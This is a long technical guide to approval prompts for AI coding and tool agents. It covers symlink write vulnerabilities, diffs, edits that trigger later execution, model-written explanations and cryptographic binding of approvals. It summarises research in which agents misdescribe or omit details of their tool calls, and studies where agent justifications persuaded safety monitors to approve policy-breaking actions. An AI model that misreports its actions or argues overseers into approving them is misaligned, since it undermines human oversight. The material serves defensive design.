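| Amazon Q Developer | A vulnerability | Fixed |
| Cursor | A vulnerability | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A vulnerability | Fixed |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report | No fix by July |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report | No fix by July |
| Claude Code | Not a vulnerability | Warning already in place, according to Anthropic |

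Amazon disclosed the vulnerabilities before Wiz did, in AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), dated June 23. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12958 (GCVE-0-2026-12958)* (2026), the matching entry in a public database, advises users to install version 1.69.0 or later of the language server, the background program behind the assistant.

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before the session starts. Anthropic considered the case outside its threat model because a user who trusts a folder and then approves an edit is responsible for that decision. The company also told reporters that it had added protections before Wiz's report, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. Forkast dates the warning about symbolic links to version 2.1.32, released on February 5, 2026.

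Anthropic has a point about trust, because anyone who runs a project's tests or build scripts already lets code from that folder act with their own permissions, and no approval prompt can make a bad folder safe. The argument is weaker for the edit itself, because a person can be responsible for the decision to change a file only if the prompt names that file. Trust in a folder also doesn't obviously extend to files outside it. A warning that gives the file's real location answers both objections, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether omitting the warning would count as a vulnerability.

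Wiz advised vendors to resolve links before asking for approval and to flag any write that lands outside the project. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code now describes a similar approach, in which a write that resolves outside the permitted folders isn't approved automatically, even in the mode that automatically approves file edits. On October 30, Anthropic added a setting that makes the file-editing tools refuse paths outside the working folders in every mode. Zed, a code editor that wasn't among the six, also asks for permission when a link leads outside the project, as the source code change *agent* shows.

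### Choosing which marks to show

If a client marked every new recipient, outside domain, public destination and unusual path, most prompts would have two or three marks, and people would stop reading them. NVIDIA warns of this kind of habituation to approvals in general.

A mark that covers fewer errors can still help approvers catch more of them if it appears less often and they check it more reliably. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 emails, 5 of which have a wrong recipient. A mark for first-time recipients appears on 100 emails, including 4 of the 5 errors, or one error per 25 marks. A mark for any address outside the company appears on 600 emails, including all 5 errors, or one error per 120 marks. If approvers check a fraction *p* of the first-time marks and *q* of the outside marks, they catch 4*p* errors with the first and 5*q* with the second. The first-time mark does better whenever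 *p* is more than 1.25 times *q*, which is plausible because it appears a sixth as often.

"First time" has to refer to the user's own actions. If the agent adds a contact and then emails it, the address is still new. The client can treat an address as known if it appears in the user's sent mail or if the user typed it into the request. Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar rule to code repositories. According to Anthropic, its classifier treats the remotes that the project had when the session started as trusted, but not remotes added or redirected during the session.

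Whether a destination is public often matters more than whether it is new. Posting a draft to a familiar but public repository can do more damage than sending it to one new colleague. The call itself rarely shows whether a destination is public, because `acme/site` looks the same whether two people can read it or everyone can. The client has to query the hosting service and should show "public", "private" or "couldn't check", without presenting an unchecked destination as private. A numeric address on the local network, such as `192.168.1.20`, is private only in that the data stays nearby, and the machine there may still share the file with the whole office.

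A mark can also depend on the combination of file path and destination. Agents routinely read settings files and often upload files, so neither action deserves much attention on its own. But uploading a credentials file to an outside host is rare and deserves the client's strongest mark.

Before adding a mark, a developer can replay a month of real calls and count how many prompts would carry it. If most of them would, the marked information should appear as ordinary text in the destination row instead. In a similar case, on November 3, 2026, Anthropic added a prompt to Claude Code before any web or shell call that would send the user's account email address to the network. Six days later it dropped the prompt and kept only an automatic refusal for one narrow kind of shell command, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer pause for approval.

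## Showing file changes before they are written

A prompt that names the right file still has to show how the file will change. The clearest way is a diff, a list of the differences between two versions of a text, in which a minus sign marks each removed line and a plus sign each added one. Suppose an agent proposes to change one line of `settings.toml`, an invented 400-line file that configures a company's servers:

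```
settings.toml      1 line removed, 1 line added
@@ -209,7 +209,7 @@
 [backups]
 folder = "/srv/backups"
 schedule = "daily"
-keep_days = 30
+keep_days = 3
 compress = true
 
 [logs]
```

The `@@` line gives the position, seven lines starting at line 209 in both versions. The unchanged lines are context, and here they show that the new value applies to backups, not logs.

The new file's full text would fill about 17 screens of a 24-line terminal. It would contain `keep_days = 3` somewhere, with no sign that the value used to be 30.

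The edit tool's raw arguments are short, but they can leave out where the change falls in the file and how many lines it affects. Claude Code's tool takes the text to find and its replacement, so the arguments here could be just `keep_days = 30` and `keep_days = 3`, without the section heading. According to Anthropic, the old text must appear exactly once in the file unless the agent sets `replace_all`. With that option, the same arguments could change one line or fifty.

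Some clients also don't apply the arguments literally, so only the computed result shows what the file will contain. Microsoft (2025) describes a method in which a model writes an "ideal" version of the file with the suggestions merged in, and an algorithm then compares it with the actual file. finisky's blog post *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, based on observing the tool, gives a smaller example. When an edit deletes a line's text, the tool may also remove the line break after it.

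### From the proposed edit to the written file

The client can produce the diff and write the file in five steps:

1. Read the file's current bytes, *F*, and keep a copy.
2. Apply the edit to *F* in memory. The result, *G*, is the complete new file.
3. Show the difference between *F* and *G*, with a few lines of context.
4. After approval, read the file again. If it no longer equals *F*, return to step 1 and ask again.
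5. Write *G* as computed.

The client shouldn't run the edit again in step 5, because the new result might differ from the one in the diff, especially if a model does the merging.

Step 4 matters because the file's content, like a resolved path, can change while the prompt is open, for example when a code formatter runs. The version of Claude Code that finisky examined checked for changes twice, once before opening the dialog to avoid showing an outdated diff, and again after approval to protect the file. The client can't rely on the file's modification time alone, because antivirus programs and services such as Dropbox can update it without changing the content. Claude Code therefore also compared the content if it had read the whole file.

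Claude Code has since relaxed its rule to allow an edit to a file that changed after the model last read it, if the old text still matches exactly and unambiguously. This ensures that the edit replaces the intended text, but the surrounding lines may have changed. If a colleague renames `[backups]` to `[legal_records]` while the prompt is open, `keep_days = 30` still matches, but the edit now applies to legal records when the approver agreed to change backups. For an approval prompt, it seems better to compare the whole file and ask again after any change.

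Another program can still write to the file between steps 4 and 5. According to finisky, Claude Code kept that gap short by doing nothing else between the two steps. A file lock prevents such a write only if the other program respects locks.

### New files, renames and other special cases

Line-by-line comparison works poorly for some changes, so the prompt has to add information:

| Change | What a plain text diff shows | What the prompt should add |
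|---|---|---|
| New file | Every line as added | "New file" |
| Deletion | Every line as removed | "Deletes this file", and whether version control has a copy |
| Rename | A deletion and a new file | Both paths, then only the lines that differ |
| Permissions | Nothing | "Becomes executable", or who gains access |
| Binary file, such as an image | Nothing readable | Type, old and new size, and a preview if possible |
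| Generated file | Many lines that nobody reads | A summary, and the file it comes from |

Before showing a file as new, the client should check whether one already exists at that path, because Claude Code's `Write` tool and Gemini CLI's `write_file` can each create a file or overwrite an existing one. If a file exists, the prompt should show a diff against it. If a rename would replace another file, the prompt should show that file's deletion.

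A rename call gives the client both names, but a program that compares two snapshots of a folder has to infer the rename from similar content. IBM warns that checkpoint diffs in its coding assistant, Bob, may have limited rename detection. Git's diffs show whether a file has become executable but not who may read it, so the client has to get read permissions from the file system.

A common generated file is a lock file, which records the exact version of every library a project uses. A summary such as "Adds 2 packages, updates 11" is more useful than 600 changed lines, though the lines should remain available. The client should decide which files count as generated, because the agent may have written a comment such as "generated, do not review" itself.

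#### Very large diffs

If a change affects 80 files, the prompt should first list the files, with the number of lines added and removed in each. The approver can then open the unusual ones. Microsoft's *Copilot Edits* describes a view in Visual Studio that collapses every file to its header, with controls to accept or undo each file or each block of changes.

The client can also group identical edits. If an agent renames a function across a project, the single entry "`get_total` becomes `get_sum` on 412 lines" can describe nearly all the changes, so the approver can focus on the five lines that don't fit the pattern. The client has to compute the groups itself rather than ask the agent for a summary.

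Long lines need wrapping, or part of the change may be outside the window. People who review in several sittings also need to know which files they have already reviewed. In VS Code, a "reviewed" mark disappears if the user or the agent changes the file again, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*.

### Spaces, line endings and text direction

Many review tools can hide changes that affect only spaces. That helps after a reformatting, but the setting shouldn't be on by default in an approval prompt, because spaces have meaning in some languages. Here is a change to a Python program:

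```
 if backup_ok:
     log("backup complete")
-    delete(old_backup)
+delete(old_backup)
```

Suppose an agent removes four spaces of indentation from a line that deletes an old backup. Before the change, the program deleted the old backup only if the new one had succeeded. Now it always deletes it. A view that ignores spaces would show no change. The prompt should show the change and label it "only indentation differs", because the two versions of the line look so similar.

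Line endings cause the opposite problem. Windows and Unix programs mark the end of a line with different bytes, so converting a file from one form to the other changes every line without changing how it looks. For `settings.toml`, the prompt would show 400 lines removed and 400 apparently identical ones added. The prompt should report the conversion in one sentence and show any other changes separately. Ideally, the tool would keep the original line endings. According to finisky, Claude Code's tool detects a file's line endings and restores them when it writes.

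GitHub displays a warning above files that contain text-direction marks, and VS Code highlights invisible and easily confused characters by default. An approval prompt should put its warning on the affected line and show the marks as visible codes, as it should for any other argument. It should also distinguish marks that the edit adds from marks already in the file, because a project with Arabic or Hebrew text may have hundreds of legitimate ones.

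### Asking first or writing first

Many clients save an agent's edits immediately and then offer to undo them. According to Microsoft, edits awaiting review in VS Code with Copilot are already on disk, and "Keep" only clears their pending state. GitHub (2025) explained that it named the buttons "Keep" and "Undo" to better reflect what was happening. Cursor's *Agent Security* also states that changes save to disk immediately. Gemini CLI instead shows a diff before it modifies any file, according to Google's *File management with Gemini CLI*.

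| Client | Ordinary edit inside the project | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks first | Other modes can skip the prompt |
| Gemini CLI | Asks first | – |
| VS Code with Copilot | Writes first | Can ask first for files that match the user's patterns |
| Cursor | Writes first | Asks first for configuration files |
| Codex, in its `Auto` setting | Writes first | Keeps `.git` read-only |

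For Claude Code, the mode matters more than the product, because auto mode, now the default in the terminal and VS Code, has no routine prompts, according to Anthropic. OpenAI recommends `Auto` for Codex in version-controlled folders and read-only access elsewhere. Many people can no longer use Gemini CLI. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* set June 18, 2026, as the date Gemini CLI would stop serving free, Pro and Ultra users. One user who switched to Antigravity CLI complained in *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features* that it wrote files without asking, even with its permission setting on "request-review".

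Users can easily misunderstand these settings. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, Akrm_Al-Hakimi expected "Ask Every Time" to hold back file edits, as the setting's description suggested. According to the reply, the setting covered only terminal commands and calls to outside tools.

#### Between the write and the undo

Suppose the agent changes `keep_days` from 30 to 3 before showing the user the diff. A minute later, the backup program rereads its settings and deletes every backup more than three days old. When the user then sees the diff and clicks "Undo", the setting returns to 30, but the deleted backups are not restored.

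Many programs on a developer's computer react when a file is saved. Cursor warns that with automatic reloading on, an agent's changes may run before anyone can review them. In *Agent mode is saving file changes before I can have reviewed / Accepted*, a user described a web page reloading and a Python server resyncing after edits the user hadn't accepted. Tests and file-syncing services can also pick up the new version.

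Undoing can also remove too much. Kiro, a coding agent from AWS, restores a snapshot of the whole file, so the user loses anything they typed into it after the snapshot. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and rollback*, the company's agent Hermes keeps the user's own edits unless told otherwise. Undoing can also miss some changes. Anthropic says Claude Code's rewind function skips linked files and most edits by subagents, the helper agents that work on part of a task.

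If an agent writes its changes before the user reviews them, it can run the tests on its own edits and correct mistakes, and the user can review one finished change instead of approving many fragments that make little sense separately. This is probably the better approach for ordinary source code that is under version control and that no program reloads automatically, but it is a poor choice for the settings of a running service.

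A separate copy of the project, which Git calls a worktree, lets the agent edit and test files before the user reviews the complete diff and merges it into the real project. Until the merge, the running program reads the original files. The copy needs some preparation because it lacks files that Git doesn't track, such as local passwords and installed libraries.

Snapshots are useful even when the client asks for approval before writing a file. When the user approves an edit, Gemini CLI can save the project and the pending call just before it writes the change. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, restoring that snapshot brings back the original approval prompt. The feature is off by default.

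### Edits that make something run later

A small edit to some files can cause a command to run without a further prompt:

| File | When its commands can run |
|---|---|
| `Makefile`, `build.rs` | At the next build |
| `package.json`, under `scripts` | When someone installs, tests or builds the project |
| `.husky/`, `.pre-commit-config.yaml` | At the next commit |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | When someone starts the task, or in some cases opens the folder |
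| `.mcp.json` | When the client next starts the listed servers |
| Agent hooks | On events such as the user sending a message |

The approver sees an edit to a hook or a server's start command as text, but approving it may mean approving a command that runs later. NVIDIA notes that hooks and the commands that start servers often run outside the agent's sandbox. A hook in a shared project can also affect everyone who copies the project.

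The prompt should mark files that another program runs automatically, or during a routine action that the user wouldn't think of as running new code. Marking every program file would be useless, because nearly all source code runs eventually. The mark should show when the file will run, for example "Git will run this at your next commit".

According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a list of protected paths that includes `.husky`, `.vscode`, `.devcontainer` and `.mcp.json`, and ordinary allow rules don't approve writes to them in advance. The list doesn't include `package.json` or `Makefile`. The omission may be deliberate, since agents edit these files constantly, often just to change a version number. A client could mark fewer changes by checking which part of the file is edited. It should mark a new command under `scripts`, but not a correction to the project's description.

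### What a diff cannot show

A client can compute a diff in advance only if it can determine what the edit will do. With a shell command such as `sed -i s/30/3/ settings.toml`, the client receives only the command, and the program changes the file itself. VS Code's list of pending edits omits such changes, and Anthropic says Claude Code's rewind can't undo them. The client can compare the folder before and after the command, but this shows the changes in advance only if the command first runs in isolation. Hermes takes a snapshot before terminal commands. Running a plain `git diff` afterwards misses new, untracked files.

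A diff also doesn't show what the new text will do. An approver who reads `keep_days = 3` may not know that the company must keep its records for a month. In code, an edit may affect lines in a file it doesn't change. The client can run the tests and list the places that use a changed setting or function, but the list may be incomplete and the tests may not cover every effect of the change.

### Checks for the display

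A developer can test most of this with a temporary folder and a few scripted edits:

- Apply the full displayed diff to a copy of *F*. The result should equal *G*, byte for byte. The test files should include some with tabs, Windows line endings and no line break at the end.

- Change the file while the prompt is open, then approve. The client should show a new diff and write nothing yet. If only the modification time has changed, the approval should go through.

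- Have the agent edit three files and two places in one of them. The display should list every change. Cursor had a known bug in which only the first diff appeared, according to a reply in *Cursor's Agent automatic apply changes to my files*.

- Change only the indentation of one line, then only a file's executable setting. Neither display should be empty.

- Add a command to `package.json` and a hook to `.husky`. Both prompts should carry the mark for later execution.

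- Watch the folder with a program that records every write. A client that claims to ask first should write nothing to the project before approval, or after a refusal.

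## Explanations written by a model beside the raw arguments

Many approvers won't know what a command does even if the prompt shows it in full, splits it into its parts and resolves every path. A plain-language explanation would help them if it were accurate and left out nothing important. How far they can rely on it depends mostly on who wrote it and what information it was based on.

### Three descriptions of one command

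Suppose the agent proposes this command, which tidies a folder of exported data:

```
find exports -name '*.csv' -mtime +30 -delete
```

The prompt could put any of three texts beside it:

| Text | Who writes it, and from what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | The acting agent, from its whole session | "Cleaning up the old exports, as you asked" |
| Separate explanation | Another model, from the call alone | "Deletes CSV files in `exports` and its subfolders that are more than 30 days old" |
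| Template | Client code, which fills values into a fixed sentence | "Deletes files in `/home/ana/acme/exports`" |

Only the agent can describe the purpose of the call, but a mistake or a prompt injection may have distorted its description. Even an accurate description tends to cover the task rather than the exact arguments. For example, "old exports" could mean files from last month or from last year.

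The model that writes the separate explanation isn't given the web page or email that may have misled the agent, but it can still get the command wrong. The example in the table is slightly wrong, because `find` rounds age down to whole days, so `+30` matches only files at least 31 days old. That error hardly matters, but a mistake about the order of the arguments would. `find` evaluates its conditions from left to right, so if `-delete` came straight after `exports`, the command would delete the entire folder. An explanation based on the words but not their order could be the same for both commands.

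Wang and colleagues also point out that whatever misled the agent may mislead a second model that checks it. One remedy they mention is to restrict what the second model reads and decides. An explainer that receives only the call is restricted in this way, but the call can still contain text from elsewhere that could mislead it, such as a comment in a script.

A template gives the same sentence for the same input, and nothing written in the call can change its rules. Its errors come from the rules the developer wrote. Release notes copied in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* record that Claude Code had summarized some commands that delete or overwrite files, including `find` with `-delete`, as searches or reads. They also mention a misleading warning about `rm` on some commands that didn't contain it. Once developers know of such an error, they can correct the rule for all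 later calls. Coverage is a bigger limitation, because no developer can write a template for every program. Weng's analyzer, which works from fixed rules, couldn't explain most of the ordinary commands in its test, while a model will attempt to explain all of them.

### What clients offer

Claude Code has used all three kinds of text at some point, though not always in the approval prompt. The agent attaches descriptions to its tool calls. Until version 2.1.257, according to Anthropic, pressing Ctrl+E at a prompt for a Bash or PowerShell command showed a model-generated explanation of the command. That version came out on September 1, 2026, and *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists the removal among the breaking changes but gives no reason. Few people may have known about the shortcut, so its removal isn't evidence that explanations don't work.

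Since June 25, 2026, Anthropic has shown users a model-written explanation when auto mode's classifier denies a call. The explanation appears in the session's transcript and in a list of recent denials, where users can approve some blocked calls. On October 30, Anthropic changed the list so that users can't approve a call unless they can read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window. An approval prompt could follow the same rule, so that an explanation never replaces a call that doesn't fit on the screen.

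OpenAI's interface for outside servers leaves any explanation to the developers who build on it.

### Why approvers might need one

Someone who asks an agent to prepare a sales report may never have used a shell. If the agent asks to run `find`, this person can only approve the command on trust or refuse it because it is unfamiliar, without judging whether it is safe. In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An explanation could help testers who misunderstood a command but not those who never read it, and the figure doesn't separate the two groups.

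Explanations can also convey things that a parser's breakdown doesn't. A list of the parts of a `find` command would contain the same entries wherever `-delete` appeared, but a good explanation would change with its position, because that can affect which files are deleted. A model can write in the approver's language too, and at a suitable level of detail.

The objection is that approvers may read only the explanation, especially when it is easy to read and the command is difficult. Their decision then depends on how accurate and complete the explanation is.

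### A true sentence that leaves something out

An explanation can mislead by omitting one detail. In Kodathala and colleagues' example of an email with a hidden copy, the agent says it is sending `report.txt` to the boss's address with the subject "Weekly report". This matches the user's request but leaves out the hidden copy.

The description is true, but it doesn't mention `bcc`, the field for blind copies, which contains the only problem. An approver who carefully compared the description with the request would find that they match.

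All 15 language models that reviewed the email approved it when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card built from the call. One of them approved it because "The action matches the user's request exactly", but objected to "a recipient the user never requested" when it saw the card.

### Fifteen models as approvers

The email was one of 34 items in that experiment. In 23 of them, the call did something harmful that the user hadn't asked for. The other 11 were harmless but looked a little unusual, such as a large payment that the user had requested. The 15 models came from nine vendors and included expensive and cheap ones.

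Each model received the user's own words and one of three views of the proposed action: the agent's narration alone, the card with the narration in a box labeled as untrusted, or the card without the narration. It was told to approve only what the user had asked for. Each model judged every item four times in each view, once at the most repeatable setting and three times with more randomness, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

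| | Narration only | Card with narration | Card alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 0.30 | 0.98 | about 0.98 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 0.16 | about 0.19 |

The last column is an average of the published rates for each model. All 15 models caught more attacks with the card than with the narration. The best model caught 52% from the narration and the weakest caught 90% from the card, so the source of the text mattered more than the choice of model.

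The results by type of attack show that the narration was useful where it happened to copy the argument that mattered. When the call went to a host with a lookalike name, the models caught 96% of the attacks from the narration, because the agent had repeated the suspicious name. When the call had a hidden extra recipient or the agent misdescribed the call, they caught none of the attacks from the narration and all of them from the card. The card's weakest results came from calls in which one value had been swapped for another plausible one, but the models still caught 88% of those.

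With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. In most of these refusals, the models cited the dummy text in the message bodies, which the narration didn't repeat. Without those refusals the rate would be about 2%, and the remaining refusals all involved a single payment whose memo mentioned an earlier credit. The dummy text can't explain the card's success, because the catch rate would still be 0.92 if every attack the models refused while citing that text counted as a miss.

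The rise from 0.30 to 0.98 doesn't estimate what a client would gain in practice, because the researchers wrote the items by hand and designed many of them so that the narration gave no sign of a problem. One attack and one harmless request had identical narrations, so no approver who saw only the narration could have told them apart. The experiment shows that a careful reader can't recover information that the narration omits, and that current models use that information well when they have it.

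Removing the narration from the card made almost no difference, changing at most 2 of the 34 decisions for any model at the repeatable setting. Models caught about as many attacks when the card had neither the agent's text nor the "untrusted" label, so the label doesn't seem to explain the refusals in the email example. Models refused harmless calls slightly more often without the narration. This could mean that an honest sentence reassures an approver, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

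### When the agent lies about its calls

Kodathala and colleagues also ran their AgentDojo simulation with false narration. The agent described the call that the user was expecting and requested the injected one instead. Two simulated approvers then decided what to allow. One compared whatever the display showed with the user's task, and the other believed the agent's words whenever they were on the screen. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

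| Approver | Narrated card | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the display with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's words | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

For the approver that compares, the trusted card stopped every attack that reached a prompt. The remaining attack success rate of 0.03 came from actions that the policy allowed without a prompt, such as fetching a web page. The narrated card did badly on every type of task, with attack success rates ranging from 0.30 on travel tasks to 0.80 on Slack tasks.

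The trusted card did not protect the approver that believes the agent until the explanation was removed. This is largely because the researchers programmed that approver to ignore the card's other fields and the word "untrusted". The result shows how much protection the explanation could remove if people behaved this way, but not how many people do. The cryptographic signature in the same design wouldn't help such a person either, because it would cover the real call, while the person would have read only the false account of it.

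### Why the explanation harmed one approver and not the other

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether an explanation on the card does harm because their approvers read different amounts of the card. The language models read all of it, including the recipients and amounts, and had instructions to compare it with the user's request. When the agent's explanation contradicted those fields, they relied on the fields. The simulated approver did not read as far as those fields.

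People probably fall somewhere between checking the raw arguments and reading only the model's explanation. Someone who checks the recipients at the first prompt of the day may read only the explanation at the fortieth. A client can't detect how carefully someone is reading, so it makes sense to design the prompt for a hurried reader.

Collapsing the agent's explanation by default helps human reviewers, because anyone who doesn't expand it sees an approval prompt without an explanation. It doesn't help an automated reviewer, which receives the text even if the interface hides it, so the client has to leave the explanation out of that reviewer's input.

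### Justifications as well as descriptions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. The client removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of the calls and the output of earlier tools, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs on real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. The classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tools' output. The test added both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the agent's messages. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. An approver evidently needs the user's request much more than the agent's commentary.

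*Evaluating AI Agent Persuasion of Safety Monitors* (2025) measured the effect of justifications more directly. Across 40 tasks, a reviewer model approved 7% of policy-breaking actions when it saw only the action. When the most persuasive of three agents could also justify the action, approval rose to 43%. The agent had up to five attempts in a conversation, far more than a caption on a prompt would allow. The models are also more than a year old.

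That reviewer could see the action throughout, which makes the result harder to reconcile with the card experiment, where the explanation box did no harm. The results probably differ because the agents behaved differently. In most of the card experiment, the agent's text misdescribed the call or left something out, and the card's fields exposed it. In the persuasion study, the agent argued that the visible action was acceptable. Displaying a call accurately can expose a false description of it, but doesn't rebut a bad argument for the action.

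A follow-up, *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring*, added a second model to check the agent's claims. This reduced approvals of policy-breaking actions by up to 45% when the checker and the reviewer came from different model families, compared with 6% when the same model did both jobs. A client that offers separate explanations might therefore benefit from generating them with a model from a different family than the agent's. This is only a reasonable guess, because the study tested models that check claims, not models that explain tool calls.

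### Where to put the explanation, and what to allow in it

The prompt should show the call and the client's own template first, with any model-written text underneath. This order matters most on a small screen, where an explanation at the top could push the arguments out of sight.

A separate explanation should describe only what the call does. It shouldn't recommend approval or call the action safe, because a model that receives only the call can't know what the user wanted. Even Anthropic's classifier, which sees the user's messages, let through 17% of 52 real actions that went too far, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The sample is small, but it suggests that models are better at working out what a command does than whether someone agreed to it.

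The label should name the explanation's writer and the writer's sources. Kodathala and colleagues label the text as written by the agent and possibly false. For a separate model's explanation, the label could be "Written by an AI model that was given only this command. It may be wrong." The common label "AI-generated" would fit both, so the approver couldn't tell from it whether the agent or a separate model wrote the explanation.

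The client should print either text as plain characters inside a fixed box, with a limit on length. Text with headings, links or warning symbols could imitate the client's own notes. The client should also escape invisible characters, as it does in arguments.

Approval prompts should collapse the agent's description by default, and could often omit it. Whether to hide a separate explanation is harder to decide, because the people who need it most may not think to look for it. A visible "Explain this command" button next to the command seems the best compromise, because it doesn't distract approvers who can read the command, and those who can't don't have to know a keyboard shortcut.

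Asking for an explanation also sends the call to another model, possibly at another company, before anyone has approved it. The client should mask secrets first and tell the user which company will receive the call if that company doesn't already handle the session. It should request the explanation only once the arguments are final, and discard it if any of them change. It should also reserve space for the explanation so that the "Allow" button doesn't move as the user tries to press it.

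#### Linking each claim to the call

The client can ask the model to attach each claim to the part of the call that supports it:

```
Command     find exports -name '*.csv' -mtime +30 -delete
This app:   deletes files in /home/ana/acme/exports

Explanation by an AI model given only this command (may be wrong)
  "Looks in exports and its subfolders"    find exports
  "for names ending in .csv"               -name '*.csv'
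  "unchanged for at least 31 days"         -mtime +30
  "and deletes what it finds"              -delete
```

Hossain and colleagues' interface similarly links its one-sentence summary to recorded events. The links let approvers check a claim without reading the whole command, and let someone who can't read shell syntax at least learn which part does what.

Client code can verify some of this without interpreting the explanation. It can confirm that every linked part occurs in the call and list the parts that no claim covers. In the email example, the agent's sentence would cover the main recipient, the subject and the report, so the client could add "Not covered by the explanation: `arg.bcc`" to the prompt.

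The links don't prove that a claim is true, though. If `-delete` came straight after `exports`, the same four claims could link to the same four parts. Every link would be valid and every part would be covered, but the explanation would be wrong about which files the command deletes.

A developer can look for such errors by having the model explain pairs of calls that differ in one detail with a large effect. The two calls might differ in where `-delete` appears, which path is the source of a copy and which is the destination, or whether a file name containing a space is in quotation marks. If the model often writes the same explanation for both calls in a pair, the client shouldn't offer explanations for that tool.

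## Making sure the approved call is the one that runs

Even if an approval prompt shows every argument correctly, the wrong call can run because an argument can change after the click. Suppose Ana's company runs a small program before each upload that changes the destination folder to the one for the current quarter. At 23:58 on September 30, Ana reads the prompt and approves an upload to `finance/q3`. The program runs just after midnight and changes the folder to `finance/q4`. Nothing ties her approval to the arguments she saw, so the file goes to `finance/q4`.

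Effect binding makes an approval valid for one exact call, so any other call needs its own approval. Banks in the European Union must already bind approvals to two fields of a payment.

### The payment rule and the signing principle

If a bank's one-time code proves only that someone has the customer's phone, a code meant to approve €50 to a plumber could also approve €5,000 to a stranger. EU Regulation 2018/389 addresses this for remote payments with a requirement called dynamic linking. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the code must be specific to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while authenticating, and changing either invalidates the code.

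Every payment has those two fields, but in a tool call any argument could matter, so the binding has to cover the whole call.

A related principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign," holds that signers should see exactly what their signature covers. They can't count on this if the display belongs to someone who benefits from a mismatch. The usual remedy is a trusted path, a connection between trusted software and the person that no other program can alter. A hardware wallet provides one by showing the payment on its own screen before signing. An agent's approval prompt often lacks one because it appears in a chat window or terminal that the agent's own program controls. Weng's consent integrity applies the same principle to shell commands.

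### Binding the upload call

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, ASU (short for Agent Step-Up), runs on a separate machine from the agent. It would handle the upload roughly as follows:

1. Normalize the call: fill in defaults, resolve the path, and arrange everything in a fixed set of fields, including an expiry time.
2. Write the fields in canonical form, following a standard called RFC 8785.
3. Compute the digest *h* of that text with SHA-256.
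4. Store the call and give the agent only an identifier for the pending approval.
5. Combine *h*, the identifier and a random one-time number into a challenge, *k*.
6. Draw the approval card from the stored call on the approver's phone, and have the phone sign *k* with a passkey.
7. Check the signature. When the agent returns with the identifier, mark the approval as used and run the stored call.
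8. If the agent also sends arguments and their digest isn't *h*, refuse.

The canonical form of the upload might look like this, with line breaks added here for reading:

```
{"arguments":{"note":"cTMgdG90YWxz","overwrite":true,
"path":"/home/ana/acme/reports/q3.csv",
"url":"https://files.example.net/in?folder=finance%2Fq3"},
"expires":"2026-10-01T09:15:00Z","server":"office-files",
"session":"s-81","tool":"upload_file"}
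```

The digest and the challenge are then:

- *h* = SHA-256(canonical form of the call)
- *k* = SHA-256(canonical form of the identifier, *h* and the one-time number)

SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit digest. If the folder changes from `q3` to `q4`, *h* changes completely. No two different texts are known to have the same SHA-256 digest, so comparing digests is as good as comparing the texts.

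Without the one-time number or a new identifier for each request, two requests for the same upload would have the same challenge, so the signature on one would also be valid for the other. The expiry time prevents the agent from using Monday's approval on Friday.

### Equal calls need equal bytes

A program can write the same JSON object in many ways, with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and each version has a different digest. AegisAgent (2026), a small open-source project, needed identical digests from four implementations in different programming languages and concluded that it had to specify the exact bytes to hash. RFC 8785 defines a standard way to write JSON so that these bytes match. It sorts the field names, drops the spaces between elements, and allows only one way to write each number and each character. For example, `10`, `10.0` and `1e1` all become `10`,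 and `finance\u002fq3` becomes `finance/q3`.

The standard treats numbers as JavaScript does, so long account numbers should be text to keep all their digits.

If normalization leaves paths alone, `reports/q3.csv` and the full path to the same file have different digests, and the approver gets a needless second prompt. If it removes too much, different calls share a digest. Kodathala and colleagues describe reducing web addresses to the scheme, host, port and path, which drops the query. A client for the upload tool has to keep the query because it contains the folder. Otherwise, calls that send the file to `finance/q3` and `public/q3` would have the same digest.

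Running the call that the gateway stored and displayed limits the damage from this kind of mistake, because the agent has no chance to replace the call. If the gateway instead compares digests and then runs the arguments the agent resends, anything that normalization removed can change unnoticed.

A digest also protects only the fields that go into it. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, defines an optional digest of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the required permissions and the time. This digest helps separate systems match their records of an action, but it omits the arguments, so it wouldn't reveal a changed upload address. In *NOA Action Digest*, another individual draft, Toraman (2026) warns that matching an approval to an outside event is "strictly weaker" than establishing that the approved action took place.

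### What the passkey signs

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user, usually on a phone or laptop, and the gateway keeps the public key. To approve a call, the user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs data that includes the challenge *k* and the address of the website requesting the signature. Since *k* depends on *h*, the signature also commits the user to the stored call. Ordinary passkeys support this, so users don't need a special device.

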